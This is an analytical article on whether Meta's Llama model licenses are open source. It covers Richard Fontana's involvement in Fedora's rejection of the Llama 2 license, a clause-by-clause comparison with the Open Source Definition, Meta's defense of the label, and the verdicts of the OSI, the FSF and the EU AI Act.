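# Richard Fontana on whether Meta's Llama licenses are open source

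## What the Llama licenses say and what the Open Source Definition requires

Richard Fontana is a lawyer specializing in open source and free software licensing. He was one of the three principal drafters of version 3 of the GNU General Public License, among the best-known free software licenses, according to Red Hat Research Quarterly's *Richard Fontana*. He has spent much of his career at the Linux company Red Hat, and now works directly for its parent, IBM, which absorbed Red Hat's legal department in early 2026, as Brockmeier (2026) reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source*. From 2013 to 2019 he was a director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licenses under it. He recalls in *Richard Fontana*, his candidate page for a later board election, that he largely oversaw the OSI's license review, the process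 for deciding whether a license officially counts as open source.

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, began releasing in 2023 and has promoted as open source. Fontana classified the Llama 2 license for the Fedora Project, a Linux distribution that rejected the license. He does not appear to have published a clause-by-clause analysis of any Llama license, so a comparison of the license texts with the Open Source Definition is an independent reading whose details can't be credited to him.

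Training a language model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. A license for the weights sets the terms for doing so. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) grants permission under the company's "intellectual property or other rights", which leaves open whether copyright protects weights. The license also works as a contract, and anyone who clicks "I Accept", uses the files, or distributes them agrees to its terms. It covers the weights and the code for running and training the model.

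The OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria, and a license must meet all of them. Under points 1 and 3, it must let people pass the software on without paying a royalty, modify it, and distribute their modified versions. Under point 7, everyone who receives a copy gets the rights that come with it without having to sign another license. Points 5 and 6 matter most for Llama. Under point 5, a license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Under point 6, it may not keep anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", and the OSI's two examples of such restrictions are a ban on business use and a ban on genetic research.

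Neither point has an exception for small groups or dangerous fields. Point 6 covers anyone and any field. The OSI's comment on it says its main purpose is to keep commercial users in, which could be read as implying an exception, but the comments are not part of the definition. Point 6's example of genetic research also suggests that it is not only about commerce.

The OSI wrote the Open Source Definition for programs. Point 2, on source code, is awkward to apply to a model because people disagree about what a model's source is. That dispute doesn't affect points 5 and 6, which a license fails if it excludes certain people or uses.

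### The Llama 2 license of July 2023

Section 1(a) of the Llama 2 license gives licensees a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the Llama materials, and under section 5(b) they own the modifications they make. Taken alone, the grant satisfies points 1 and 3 of the Open Source Definition. Distributors must include a copy of the agreement and keep a one-line copyright notice. The definition allows attribution requirements like these, and the OSI-approved MIT and Apache licenses contain similar ones. The problem is the limits Meta places on the grant.

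Under Section 2, a licensee must ask Meta for a separate license if its products and services, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release of Llama 2. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion", and the licensee has no rights under the agreement until Meta agrees.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, so the user count that matters is June's. A company with 750 million users that month, the figure that Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, gave for Snapchat earlier in the year, needs Meta's permission to put Llama 2 into a product or to try it out in a laboratory. It would still need permission if it later fell to 400 million users. A company with 690 million users in June that passes 800 million by December needs no permission, and under this version it never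 will, because later growth does not count. The affiliate rule also covers a research unit with no users of its own if its parent's apps have enough of them. The wording leaves it unclear what happens if a very large company later buys a small licensee. Meta counts customers of a licensee's software and hardware as well as users of its websites, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

This clause breaks point 5 because companies above a certain size are a group of persons, and the license denies them what it gives everyone else. It also breaks point 7, since an excluded company can get its rights only by obtaining an additional license. In practice the clause seems to affect hardly anyone. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, made roughly this observation to Robison, noting that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million users. For a start-up, the clause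 is close to irrelevant. It still breaks point 5, because that point protects "any" group, including one made up of a few enormous competitors.

Under section 1(b)(ii), the threshold does not apply to someone who receives Llama as part of "an integrated end user product". A company above the threshold may therefore use another firm's Llama-based product but has no right to the weights on their own. This arguably conflicts with point 8 of the definition, which requires that people who extract a program from the distribution it came in keep the same rights. The objection is weaker than the one based on point 5, because point 8 refers to a "particular" distribution and the exemption covers finished products in general.

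The second large problem is the acceptable-use policy, Meta's list of forbidden uses. Section 1(b)(iv) incorporates the policy into the license, so breaching the policy breaches the license. Section 6 then allows Meta to terminate the agreement, after which the licensee must delete the model. Much of Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* concerns conduct that is illegal almost everywhere, such as terrorism, human trafficking and fraud. But it also covers areas where work can be lawful, including the military, nuclear industries, espionage, guns, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery.

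Meta introduces these items as activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", but an example in its FAQ suggests that it forbids even the safe versions of them. An electric company wants to use Llama to help manage the grid of the city of Burlington, and Meta answers that it may not, without considering how dangerous the particular use would be. Meta adds that a certified operator of critical infrastructure may use Llama for work unrelated to running that infrastructure, so the electric company could presumably use it to draft letters. The policy plainly breaches point 6 because it restricts the activity, whoever carries it out.

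A license that bars the use of language models in power grids falls outside the definition even if the restriction is wise. In the 2026 talk that Brockmeier covered, Fontana made the same point about "ethical source" licenses, which are meant to keep software out of harmful uses, though he was not speaking of Llama. He described them as principled but misdirected, and as incompatible with the accepted definitions because they discriminate against specific uses. Meta invites people to ask permission for a prohibited use and promises to consider requests case by case, but the definition requires the license itself to grant the right.

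Section 1(b)(iv) makes compliance with applicable law, including trade law, a condition of using Llama, which also raises a problem under the Open Source Definition. The OSI's comment on point 5 covers almost this case. It says a license may warn people about export restrictions and remind them to obey, but may not incorporate the restrictions itself. The distinction matters because making legal compliance a license term lets Meta end the license over an alleged breach that no prosecutor has pursued. This objection carries less weight than those to the nuclear and military bans because it rests on a comment rather than on the criterion.

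Section 1(b)(v) bars licensees from using the Llama materials, "or any output or results" of them, to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. If a university group has Llama 2 write ten thousand sample answers and trains its own language model on them, it breaks the license, even though its model contains none of Meta's weights. The ban fails point 6 because building language models is a field of endeavor. In the same 2026 talk, Fontana said that licenses forbidding the use of software to create a new AI model would clearly violate the definition. He had in mind proposals by people angry about AI, whereas Meta is a company protecting its position in AI. His reasoning also applies to Meta's clause, because point 6 takes no account of motive.

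In its FAQ, Meta describes this ban more broadly than the licenses do, saying that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses restrict training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". The clause mentions only large language models, so its wording would have allowed a group to train an image classifier with the help of Llama 2.

Under section 5(c), a licensee who sues Meta or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's rights, loses the license on the day of filing. Open source lawyers accept a similar rule in the Apache license, but that rule covers only patent suits. Meta's rule also covers copyright and every other right, so a novelist who sued over Llama text that copied her book would lose permission to use the model. None of the ten points in the Open Source Definition clearly forbids this.

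### What changed from Llama 3 to Llama 4

Each later release has its own license. All of these licenses include the threshold of 700 million users and the binding use policy, but other terms appear in only some of them.

The Llama 3 license, which Meta (2024) dated 18 April 2024, kept the ban on improving other language models and added two attribution requirements. Anyone who distributes Llama 3 or a product that uses it must prominently display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and anyone who uses it to create or improve an AI model and then distributes that model must start the model's name with "Llama 3". The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* is nearly identical to Llama 2's.

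The badge requirement is compatible with the definition. Point 10 rules out terms that depend on a particular style of interface, but a licensee can place the badge on a website, in a blog post or in the documentation, so a program without a screen can comply. The naming rule is odder, because Meta requires a shared name, while point 4 lets a license require that modified versions carry a different name from the original so that users know whose work they are getting. Nothing in the ten points forbids Meta's rule outright, and calling it discrimination would be hard to justify.

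The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses banned using Llama to improve other models, but Meta removed the ban from the license for Llama 3.1, released on 23 July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a line-by-line comparison, shows the whole subsection struck out. The copy of Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* on Hugging Face confirms this, going directly from section 1(b)(iv) to section 2 with no (v) between them.

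Meta replaced the ban with a naming rule, which in 3.1 shortens the required name to "Llama" and covers models trained on Llama's outputs. The university group from the earlier example may train on its ten thousand answers, but if it releases the resulting model, the name must begin with "Llama", even though none of the weights come from Meta. A rival company would probably find that hard to accept for its flagship product. Still, the rule restricts the name and doesn't ban the training, so in this respect 3.1 is closer to the definition than its predecessors. It fails the definition anyway, because the threshold and the use policy are each enough to disqualify it.

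With Llama 3.2, released on 25 September 2024, Meta put the new restrictions in the use policy, where a hurried reader would miss them. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) still grants a "worldwide" license, but the *Use Policy* for 3.2 forbids users to circumvent or remove "usage restrictions or other safety measures", a term absent from the Llama 3 policy. This term creates a conflict with point 3 of the Open Source Definition that the earlier policies did not have, because point 3 requires a license to allow modifications, and retraining a model so that it stops refusing certain requests is a modification.

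The other addition withholds the rights of section 1(a) for multimodal models, which take images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. People who only use a finished product containing such a model are exempt. The policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 all contain this exclusion, as Meta confirms in its FAQ, which also works through some cases. An American company may have engineers in its EU office work on the models, but an engineer domiciled in the EU may not use them for a personal project. A subsidiary outside the EU may use them even if its parent is European, provided that affiliates in the EU take no part in the development or distribution.

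So the test depends on who the licensee is and hardly at all on where the work happens. This discriminates against a group of persons in the sense of point 5, and it excludes far more people than the user threshold does.

How much the exclusion covers depends on the release. Llama 3.2 included text-only models, which EU licensees could use. Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024), dated 6 December, repeats the main terms of 3.2, but the exclusion had no effect because Llama 3.3 was a text model. The exclusion covers both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, since both are natively multimodal, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) contains a worldwide grant, but the last lines of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) deny that grant to companies based in the EU, such as one in Paris.

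| Version and license date | Month in which users count | Ban on improving other language models | Required badge | Required start of model name | EU exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | June 2023 | Yes | None | None | No |
| Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | March 2024 | Yes | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Llama 3" | No |
| Llama 3.1, 23 July 2024 | June 2024 | No | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | No |
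| Llama 3.2, 25 September 2024 | August 2024 | No | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | Multimodal models |
| Llama 3.3, 6 December 2024 | November 2024 | No | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | In the policy, but no multimodal model released |
| Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | March 2025 | No | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | Both released models |

The second column shows why the threshold example needs the words "under that version". The company that grew from 690 to 800 million users in the second half of 2023 can keep using Llama 2 freely, but if it still had that many users in March 2024, it needs Meta's permission for Llama 3.

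The OSI has also found that the Llama licenses fail its definition. According to the model card in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), Meta released a 30-billion-parameter model in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license, which meets the definition and has no user threshold or use policy. Meta chose a different license for its much larger successor to Llama. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a new "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms", under which "many developers" may use the model for free, whereas Point 5 of the definition would require the license to allow this for all developers.

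## Fontana and Fedora's rejection of the Llama 2 license, 2023 to 2024

Volunteers and Red Hat employees assemble the Fedora distribution, which Red Hat sponsors, from thousands of other people's programs, released under many licenses. Fedora decides which licenses are acceptable, and in 2023 it rejected the Llama 2 license.

### How Fedora decides which licenses to accept

Fedora accepts a license if it judges it to be a free software or open source license. Under Fedora's *License Approval*, the license must provide "software freedom", meaning that it must not burden users in ways that conflict with "evolving community norms and traditions". Unlike the Open Source Definition, this test has no numbered criteria, so the result depends heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. The Fedora Council, the project's governing body, is formally responsible for the decision but normally leaves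 it to open source specialists on Red Hat's legal team, where Fontana worked at the time.

These lawyers pay attention to the OSI and to the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the non-profit that maintains the older Free Software Definition. For much of its history, Fedora gave the FSF's opinions great weight and was more skeptical of the OSI's decisions. Fedora has disagreed with each of them about a few licenses and has ruled on hundreds that neither considered. Fontana wrote in October 2022 that what Fedora allows "is not dependent on either FSF or OSI approval or opinion" (quoted in James 2022). Fedora's rejection of a license is therefore a separate judgment from the OSI's, made under a different standard.

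The standard also varies with the material. Fedora distinguishes code, documentation, fonts, firmware (the software inside devices such as wireless cards) and "content", which covers most other things, including images and audio. Code has to meet the strictest requirements. Fedora may allow a license for everything or for only one kind of material, and it puts a license that qualifies for none of them on the not-allowed list. The rules apply to whatever Fedora makes available, including the Copr repositories, where contributors publish packages outside the official distribution. The ban would therefore also cover Llama 2 weights shared through Copr.

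### The Llama 2 entry

A review begins when a Fedora contributor opens an issue in the project's public license tracker. According to Fedora's *License Review Process*, the discussion and the decision belong in that issue, and someone then adds a data file for the license. In a thread that Weimer (2022) started on Fedora's legal list, Fontana explained that the process is for licenses found in Fedora packages or in projects likely to become packages. So the Llama 2 license presumably came up because someone wanted to package something that carried it.

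Fedora's *Not-Allowed Licenses* lists the Llama 2 license and links to Meta's text but gives no reason for the rejection. The entry also has no note like those that permit some other rejected licenses in a particular package or for a limited purpose.

Fontana's name appears in the entry's history because he signed a change to it on 27 October 2023. Fontana (2023), in *LicenseRef-Llama-2.toml*, described the change as "Rename LicenseRef for Llama-2 license". (Fedora puts "LicenseRef" before the name of a rejected license that has no identifier in SPDX, a standard catalogue of licenses.) The changelog that Fedora (2023) published on 10 November, for a new release of its license data, still used an older spelling, "add not allowed license LicenseRef-LLaMA-2". It seems that somebody had already added the entry when Fontana renamed it. In March 2024, by contrast, Fontana (2024), in *LicenseRef-RSALv2.toml*,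 added the source-available license of the database company Redis, and his description of the change included "not-allowed".

Neither the Llama 2 entry nor the changelog identifies who made the decision. A participant in a Fedora ticket wrote that "Fedora Legal" had disallowed Meta's license and linked to issue 399 in the tracker, but did not name a lawyer or give a reason. No explanation by Fontana has turned up. He may well have taken part, since he was one of the specialists who handled such questions, but his signature shows only that he renamed the file. A written explanation may never have existed, because Fedora's reviewers sometimes record a decision only by labeling the issue.

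Fontana has explained some of Fedora's license decisions, but the Llama 2 rejection came without reasons that critics could dispute. In July 2022, for example, he announced that Fedora would no longer accept code under CC0, a Creative Commons license that gives up nearly all of an author's copyright. LWN's *Fedora to disallow CC0-licensed code* quotes him explaining that CC0 expressly withholds patent rights and that a consensus had formed against licenses that rule out any patent permission.

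Fedora's rejection of the Llama 2 license is still meaningful because its reviewers applied a published standard in the course of ordinary work. They needed only to tell packagers what they could ship, not to make a public point about Meta. But the listing doesn't show which clauses they objected to, or whether any one clause would have been enough for rejection. It also covers only the Llama 2 text, since Fedora normally reviews each license separately.

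Fedora's rejection of the license does not prevent users from running Llama 2 on Fedora. Fedora packages llama-cpp, a program that runs Llama and similar models, and lists it as *Port of Facebook's LLaMA model in C/C++*. Users can install it from Fedora and get the Llama 2 weights from Meta after accepting Meta's terms directly.

### The 2024 exchange on pre-trained weights

The Llama 2 decision did not settle whether Fedora could ship the weights of any model at all. That question came up when contributors were packaging PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Lawsuits over AI and copyright had made the group reluctant to include weights, so one contributor, kaitlynabdo, asked Fedora's engineering committee, FESCo, for guidance in *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*. The committee closed the ticket and sent the group to the legal list. According to another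 participant, Red Hat's lawyers had already told the group privately that this was a policy question for the committee.

Tim Flink, a Fedora contributor, then put the question to Fedora's legal mailing list, and Fontana answered on 26 February 2024. He thought weights should count as content. Fedora's examples of content included "nonfunctional data sets", and weights seemed similar because they do nothing until a program loads them. He admitted that he wasn't sure what "nonfunctional" meant and suspected that Fedora had copied the word from an old wiki page. He also thought weights fit Fedora's definition of content, which covers anything that is not clearly code, documentation, a font or firmware.

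Fontana also set out a rival view, which he thought the engineering committee might want to adopt. On this view, weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form that a compiler produces from source code, because they result from applying a training process to data. People can run object code but find it very hard to revise, so access to the source has always mattered in free software licensing. If the analogy holds, the training data corresponds to the source, and releasing weights without the data is something like releasing a program without its source code. Fontana did not endorse this view. He noted that the committee could accept the analogy and still leave weights out of the "code" category, but it did not appear to want to take a position.

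The same disagreement arose in the OSI's effort to define open source AI, where some participants insisted that the training data must be open too. Fontana told the Fedora mailing list that this debate did not settle the matter for Fedora. A package containing weights, he wrote, "is not necessarily an assertion" that the package is open source in a precise sense. He compared weights to firmware, which Fedora ships even under licenses that forbid modification, because some hardware won't work without it. He accepted that a distribution containing such material can't reasonably claim to consist entirely of free and open source software.

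Fontana's remark means that if Fedora accepted a company's weights as content, the company could not cite the package as proof that its model was open source. The standard for shipping weights is lower than the standard for calling them open source, and the Llama 2 license did not meet even the lower one.

On 1 March Fontana said more firmly that weights were content and that Fedora could include them under a license acceptable for content, although he wanted the lawyers to look at each case for an initial period. He said packagers did not have to check whether the training data was acceptable, calling such a check "highly impractical". One participant was uneasy about this and asked whether a code-writing model trained on code under the GNU General Public License might itself fall under that license. Fontana promised to add weights to the published examples of content, and Fedora now lists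 machine learning files "containing trained parameters" among them.

Other messages on the Fedora mailing list suggest that classifying weights as code or content had some practical significance, though Fontana had doubted that it had much. Ben Beasley, who helps maintain Fedora's package of the chess program Stockfish, pointed out that Fedora was already shipping weights. Stockfish needs two files of neural network coefficients to work, both under CC0. Fedora still allows CC0 for content but no longer for code, so those files would have had a licensing problem if weights were code.

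The classification also affected software that downloads weights after a user installs it. Flink explained that PyTorch's companion library for images does this, often with no warning beyond a line in a log. Fontana said that Fedora's licensing policy permitted it. Later the same day, though, he wondered whether Fedora wanted to let packages get around its licensing rules this way, and said it ought to have a consistent position. Another participant found a packaging rule against software that has to download "code bundles" to be useful. Since the rule concerned code, and the list seemed to agree that weights were content, the downloads could probably continue.

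To show why few people could produce such weights themselves, Flink cited the 3.3 million hours of processor time that Meta had used to train Llama 2. This was the only mention of Llama 2 in the exchange, and Fontana did not discuss its license.

### Why the Llama 2 license fails the rules for content

Counting weights as content doesn't help Llama 2 under Fedora's rules, though this is an inference and not something Fontana has set out. Fedora requires a content license to meet its general standard, with two exceptions: the license may restrict or prohibit modification, and it may withhold patent rights. Neither exception helps Meta much, because the Llama 2 license already lets people modify the model and its grant of rights is broad enough to include patents. The license would need an exception for limits on who may use the work and for what purposes, because it has a user threshold, a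 list of forbidden uses and a ban on improving other language models, but the content rules contain no such exception.

That is unlikely to be an oversight, because Fedora does allow one limit on use elsewhere. A firmware license may limit the firmware's use to specified hardware. When Fedora tolerates a restriction like this, it says so in the rules for that category.

Fedora's treatment of Creative Commons licenses also suggests that it does not accept limits on use, even for content. People use these licenses mainly for pictures, music and text, and Fedora has put some twenty versions of the non-commercial ones on its not-allowed list. When someone asked about such a license, Fedora contributor Tibbitts (2015) stated the principle in *CC Non-Commercial License question*: "Field of use restrictions render the content or software non-free."

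Flink told the Fedora mailing list that the weights of one image model, also from Meta, were unacceptable in a Fedora package because they were under a non-commercial Creative Commons license. Fontana later agreed that "at least some of the weights" Flink had described would fail the guidelines if Fedora packaged them directly. He may have had other models in mind, since several of Flink's examples had no explicit license. But he plainly did not think that classifying weights as content made every license for them acceptable.

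The best-known use restriction that Fedora has rejected is in the JSON License, a short and otherwise generous software license: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." A message on a Red Hat mailing list (2009) called this non-free because it was a "field of use" restriction. When Gallagher (2012) found the same sentence in a program he needed to package, Tibbitts (2012), in *License question*, told him that Fedora had already ruled against it on that ground. Tom Callaway, who laid most of the groundwork for Fedora's licensing policy, added that the software's author enjoyed the trouble the clause caused and had repeatedly refused to change it. The license is still on Fedora's not-allowed list.

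Fedora generally analyzes joke licenses as though they were serious, and it did so with the JSON License's ban on evil. A packager can't be sure that a court or a copyright holder would see the humor. If such a vague ban is enough to disqualify a license, it is hard to see how Meta's long list of specific prohibitions could pass. Meta's policy is clearer about what people may not do, since nobody can say for certain what counts as evil, but that clarity doesn't help because Fedora rejected the JSON License for restricting use.

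The comparison with the JSON License isn't exact, because that license covers software, which has to meet the stricter rules for code. The Creative Commons cases are closer to Llama 2's weights. The JSON License is closer to the code Meta released under the Llama 2 license, since the exceptions for content don't apply to code.

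## Meta's use of the term open source and the objections to it, 2023 to 2025

Meta promoted Llama 2 as open source while Fedora kept the model out of its packages. *Risks of opening up AI* (Saran, 2023) reported that, at the launch in July 2023, Meta called Llama 2 "the next generation" of its open source language model and offered it free for research and commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Facebook that "it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Some journalists adopted Meta's term without qualification, as in Confino's 2023 headline, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*.

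A year later, Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", to accompany Llama 3.1. He wrote that Meta was "taking the next steps towards open source AI becoming the industry standard" (quoted in Davies 2024, *What is open source AI*). Zuckerberg had given investors a commercial reason that February, saying that if other companies standardize on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily build innovations into its own products.

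In January 2025, the header of Meta's Llama website still advertised "open-source AI models" that people could "deploy anywhere", according to a reader's comment on Slashdot's *FSF* (2025). The models listed beneath it included Llama 3.2, whose multimodal versions Meta does not license to European companies.

Meta is more careful when asked about the license itself. Its FAQ includes the question "Are Llama models open source?", and Meta answers, without saying yes or no, that the models come under "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. A Meta spokesperson had used the same phrase in July 2023, so the company had this more accurate description available from the start.

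By July 2025, Zuckerberg was warning that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He was reconsidering which models to release, but still used "open-source" as a verb for releasing them.

### Meta's defense of the label

In March 2024, Meta defended its use of "open source" at length in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that was studying models with widely available weights. Meta (2024) accepted that the term has a specific meaning for traditional software but argued that the meaning is "less clear when applied to AI systems".

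Meta argued that many parts go into a model, including programming tools, training data, the weights and hardware, and that a developer can release some and withhold others. It said that people who have the weights can adapt a model cheaply and keep control of their own data without the original training data. It added that sharing training data can carry risks. Meta concluded that openness is a spectrum and that developers should decide how far to open each part.

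Since there was "no broad consensus on a settled definition", Meta supplied its own. It considers a model open if the company makes the model and its weights publicly available "responsibly", for both research and commercial purposes. Meta releases them with documentation and an acceptable-use policy. It presents the policy's restrictions, which disqualify Llama under the Open Source Definition, as part of its commitment to "responsible open source".

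Meta also acknowledged that business needs affect its decisions, since large models cost so much to train that releasing them may not make commercial sense. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Definition for AI Models Need a Change*, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, had already defended the Llama 2 license as a balance between the benefits of sharing information and the potential costs.

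Meta repeated the argument about definitions in October 2024, when the OSI published its Open Source AI Definition, which covers training data as well as licensing. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said in SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024), adding that earlier definitions did not cover the complexities of AI models. OODA Loop identifies the spokesperson as Faith Eischen, who also promised to keep working with the OSI "regardless of technical definitions". According to The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists*, Meta had objected that the OSI's draft was too binary, and claimed that few models met it and none of those were state of the art.

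Meta is right that the software definition leaves some questions about AI unanswered. Meta could cite Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, who said in 2023 that the licenses the OSI had approved might not meet certain needs of AI models. But those questions are about what a developer must release, and the user threshold has the same effect on weights as it would on a word processor.

Meta's own evidence also counts against its conclusion. In its comments, Meta quotes Hugging Face on how unsettled the concept of open source AI is, but Hugging Face responded to that uncertainty by preferring the terms "open science" and "open access". Meta also cites a statement in support of Llama 2 from more than 100 experts, academics and policymakers, but in the passage Meta quotes, the signatories praise "responsible and open innovation" and don't call the license open source.

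The safety argument is a reason to restrict a model, but not to call it open source. It's also unclear how much the restrictions improve safety. A fraudster probably won't obey the ban on fraud, although a law-abiding electric company will obey the ban on running a power grid with Llama. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what people do with a downloaded model unless they publish the results or send them to Meta, so it would have to learn of most breaches from someone else. The threshold of 700 million users is even harder to defend on safety grounds, because a company does not become more dangerous by passing it.

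### The verdicts of the OSI and the Free Software Foundation

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected within days of the Llama 2 launch. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed the wider access to powerful AI but said that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It found that the license failed points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, because of the user threshold and the acceptable-use policy, and asked Meta to correct its description. The OSI did not dispute that Meta might want to hold back competitors, but said that a license written for that purpose isn't open source.

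The OSI argued against limits on use because it is hard to predict what people will do with a technology. It pointed out that Linux has ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets, and argued that Meta's policy could block valuable work on controlled substances or critical infrastructure. It objected even to the requirement to obey the law, because laws differ from place to place and some are unjust.

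Maffulli went further in remarks to The Register, which Slashdot reproduced in *'Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source'*. He read the threshold as excluding Amazon, Google and any start-up that "grows as big". He was wrong about the start-up, because later growth doesn't count under the Llama 2 license.

The OSI returned to the subject in 2025, after Meta had released several more versions of Llama. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, Llama 3.x can be judged without the new Open Source AI Definition, because its licenses already fail points 5 and 6 of the ordinary Open Source Definition. Eischen's defense a few months earlier had been that no single definition of open source AI exists. Even if she was right, the licenses would still fail the older definition for reasons unrelated to AI.

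The OSI's follow-up is less accurate about the details, though its two mistakes don't change the verdict. The OSI wrote that all the earlier restrictions remained, but Meta had dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models when it released Llama 3.1. The OSI also wrote that the newer licenses excluded "any persons in the European Union" from using the model, but the exclusion covers only multimodal models.

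In January 2025, the FSF reviewed the Llama 3.1 license and announced, in a statement quoted by Slashdot, "This is not a free software license and you should not use it." It also advised against using any software released under the license. The FSF doesn't rule on what counts as open source. It said it reviewed the license because Meta was presenting it as though it gave users a degree of software freedom.

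The FSF gave three reasons. The first was that the license denies users their freedom, which for the FSF begins with "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The second was that the license claims powers for Meta that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through legislation. For example, the license forbids harassment, and Meta can decide for itself that someone is guilty of it. The third was that the license does not address the special problems that machine learning raises for software freedom.

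One Slashdot reader defended the policy with an argument that Meta had not made. The reader said victims of misuse would rather sue a rich company than a penniless bully, so Meta needs to show that it never authorized the bully's conduct. This is plausible, because although the license requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use, an indemnity from someone without money is worth little. Another reader warned that Meta could change the policy at any time. The Llama 3.1 license does incorporate the policy from a web page that Meta controls, and it has no term on whether later changes bind people who have already accepted it.

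### Other lawyers

Karen Sandler, a lawyer who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, examined the Llama 2 license for The Register. She concluded that the user threshold alone "makes it non-free and not open source". She also found the acceptable-use policy so broad that Meta could apply it subjectively, and she asked whether a mass email might count as spam, or critical writing as defamation. She also objected that she had seen no public drafting or comment process, which she considered necessary for any serious new license.

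Kyle Mitchell, another lawyer, published the comparison of the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 licenses, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, and did not say in it whether either was open source. He noticed that Meta had removed its own name from the product name, changing "Meta Llama 3" to "Llama 3.1", and wondered whether it wanted the project to look more like a community and less like one vendor's property. The Llama 3.1 license still calls the model "Meta's proprietary Llama 3.1" and gives Meta all the goodwill from other people's use of the name.

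Mitchell also criticized the OSI. The OSI's AI definition requires a model's weights to be available under "OSI-approved terms", and Mitchell (2024), in *Open Source When We Say So*, objected that this makes the OSI a gatekeeper. Even if a new license let anyone do anything with a model, the model wouldn't count as open source until the OSI approved the license. He questioned the need for "a centralized referee over a vague marketing term" and observed that Meta and OpenAI had kept using "open" as they liked despite the criticism.

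Mitchell was not defending Meta, though it is harder to accuse Meta of misusing "open source AI" if the phrase is just a vague marketing term. His complaint about gatekeeping also doesn't make the Llama license open source. As he points out, the older Open Source Definition never mentions the OSI. Anyone can compare the license with the definition's ten points and reach a conclusion without the OSI's approval.

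Kate Downing, also a lawyer, argued in July 2023 that an AI license cannot be both open and "responsible". She was writing about the RAIL licenses, a family of AI licenses that forbid certain uses, and not about Llama. But Meta combines the same two ideas when it speaks of "responsible open source".

No lawyer outside Meta appears to have published a defense of calling Llama open source, though there is some academic support for the idea that openness is a spectrum. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the division of AI into "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification inherited from open source software. Policymakers may well need finer distinctions, but a term can still apply to only part of a spectrum, as "alcohol-free" applies to only some weak beers.

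### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

The OSI has little power to stop anyone from using the term, but the term now has legal consequences in Europe. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts some open source AI from some of its rules. Under Article 2(12), the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", with exceptions that Willison (2025) quotes in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*. The exceptions are large, covering high-risk systems, prohibited practices, and systems with special transparency duties. EOLE, a European conference on open source law, lists chatbots and deepfakes among the systems with transparency duties.

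Llama is a general-purpose model that other companies build into their systems, so Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act matters more to Meta. It exempts providers of open source models from some documentation duties, unless the Act classes the model as posing a systemic risk. Providers must still publish a summary of their training content, as DailyAI's *Open Source Initiative disagrees with Meta on ‘open’ AI* notes.

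The Act describes free and open-source licenses most fully in recital 102, part of the explanatory text before the articles, but it does not list the licenses that qualify. According to the recital, a license counts as free and open source if it lets users "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" the software, data or model. The license may require users to credit the original provider and to pass the work on under the same or comparable terms. Under the recital, the weights should also be public, along with information about the model's architecture and use.

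Llama does well on publication, since Meta releases the weights and documents the models, and its "Built with Llama" badge credits the provider. The problem is permission to run the model. A company above the user threshold doesn't have it, the electric company doesn't have it for its grid, and a firm in Paris has no license to run Llama 4 for any purpose. The recital allows only conditions about credit and distribution terms, and none of these limits concerns either.

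The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give usage limits triggered by the number of users as an example of what disqualifies a license. Meta's threshold closely fits that description, so Llama almost certainly falls outside the exemption, although Meta's lawyers could reply that the recital says "users", not "all users", and never adds "for any purpose". The Decoder reports that Kai Zenner, a policy adviser at the European Parliament, has said the Act contains conflicting definitions of open source AI. EOLE's summary of its 2024 discussion had already placed Llama outside open source because of its limits on use.

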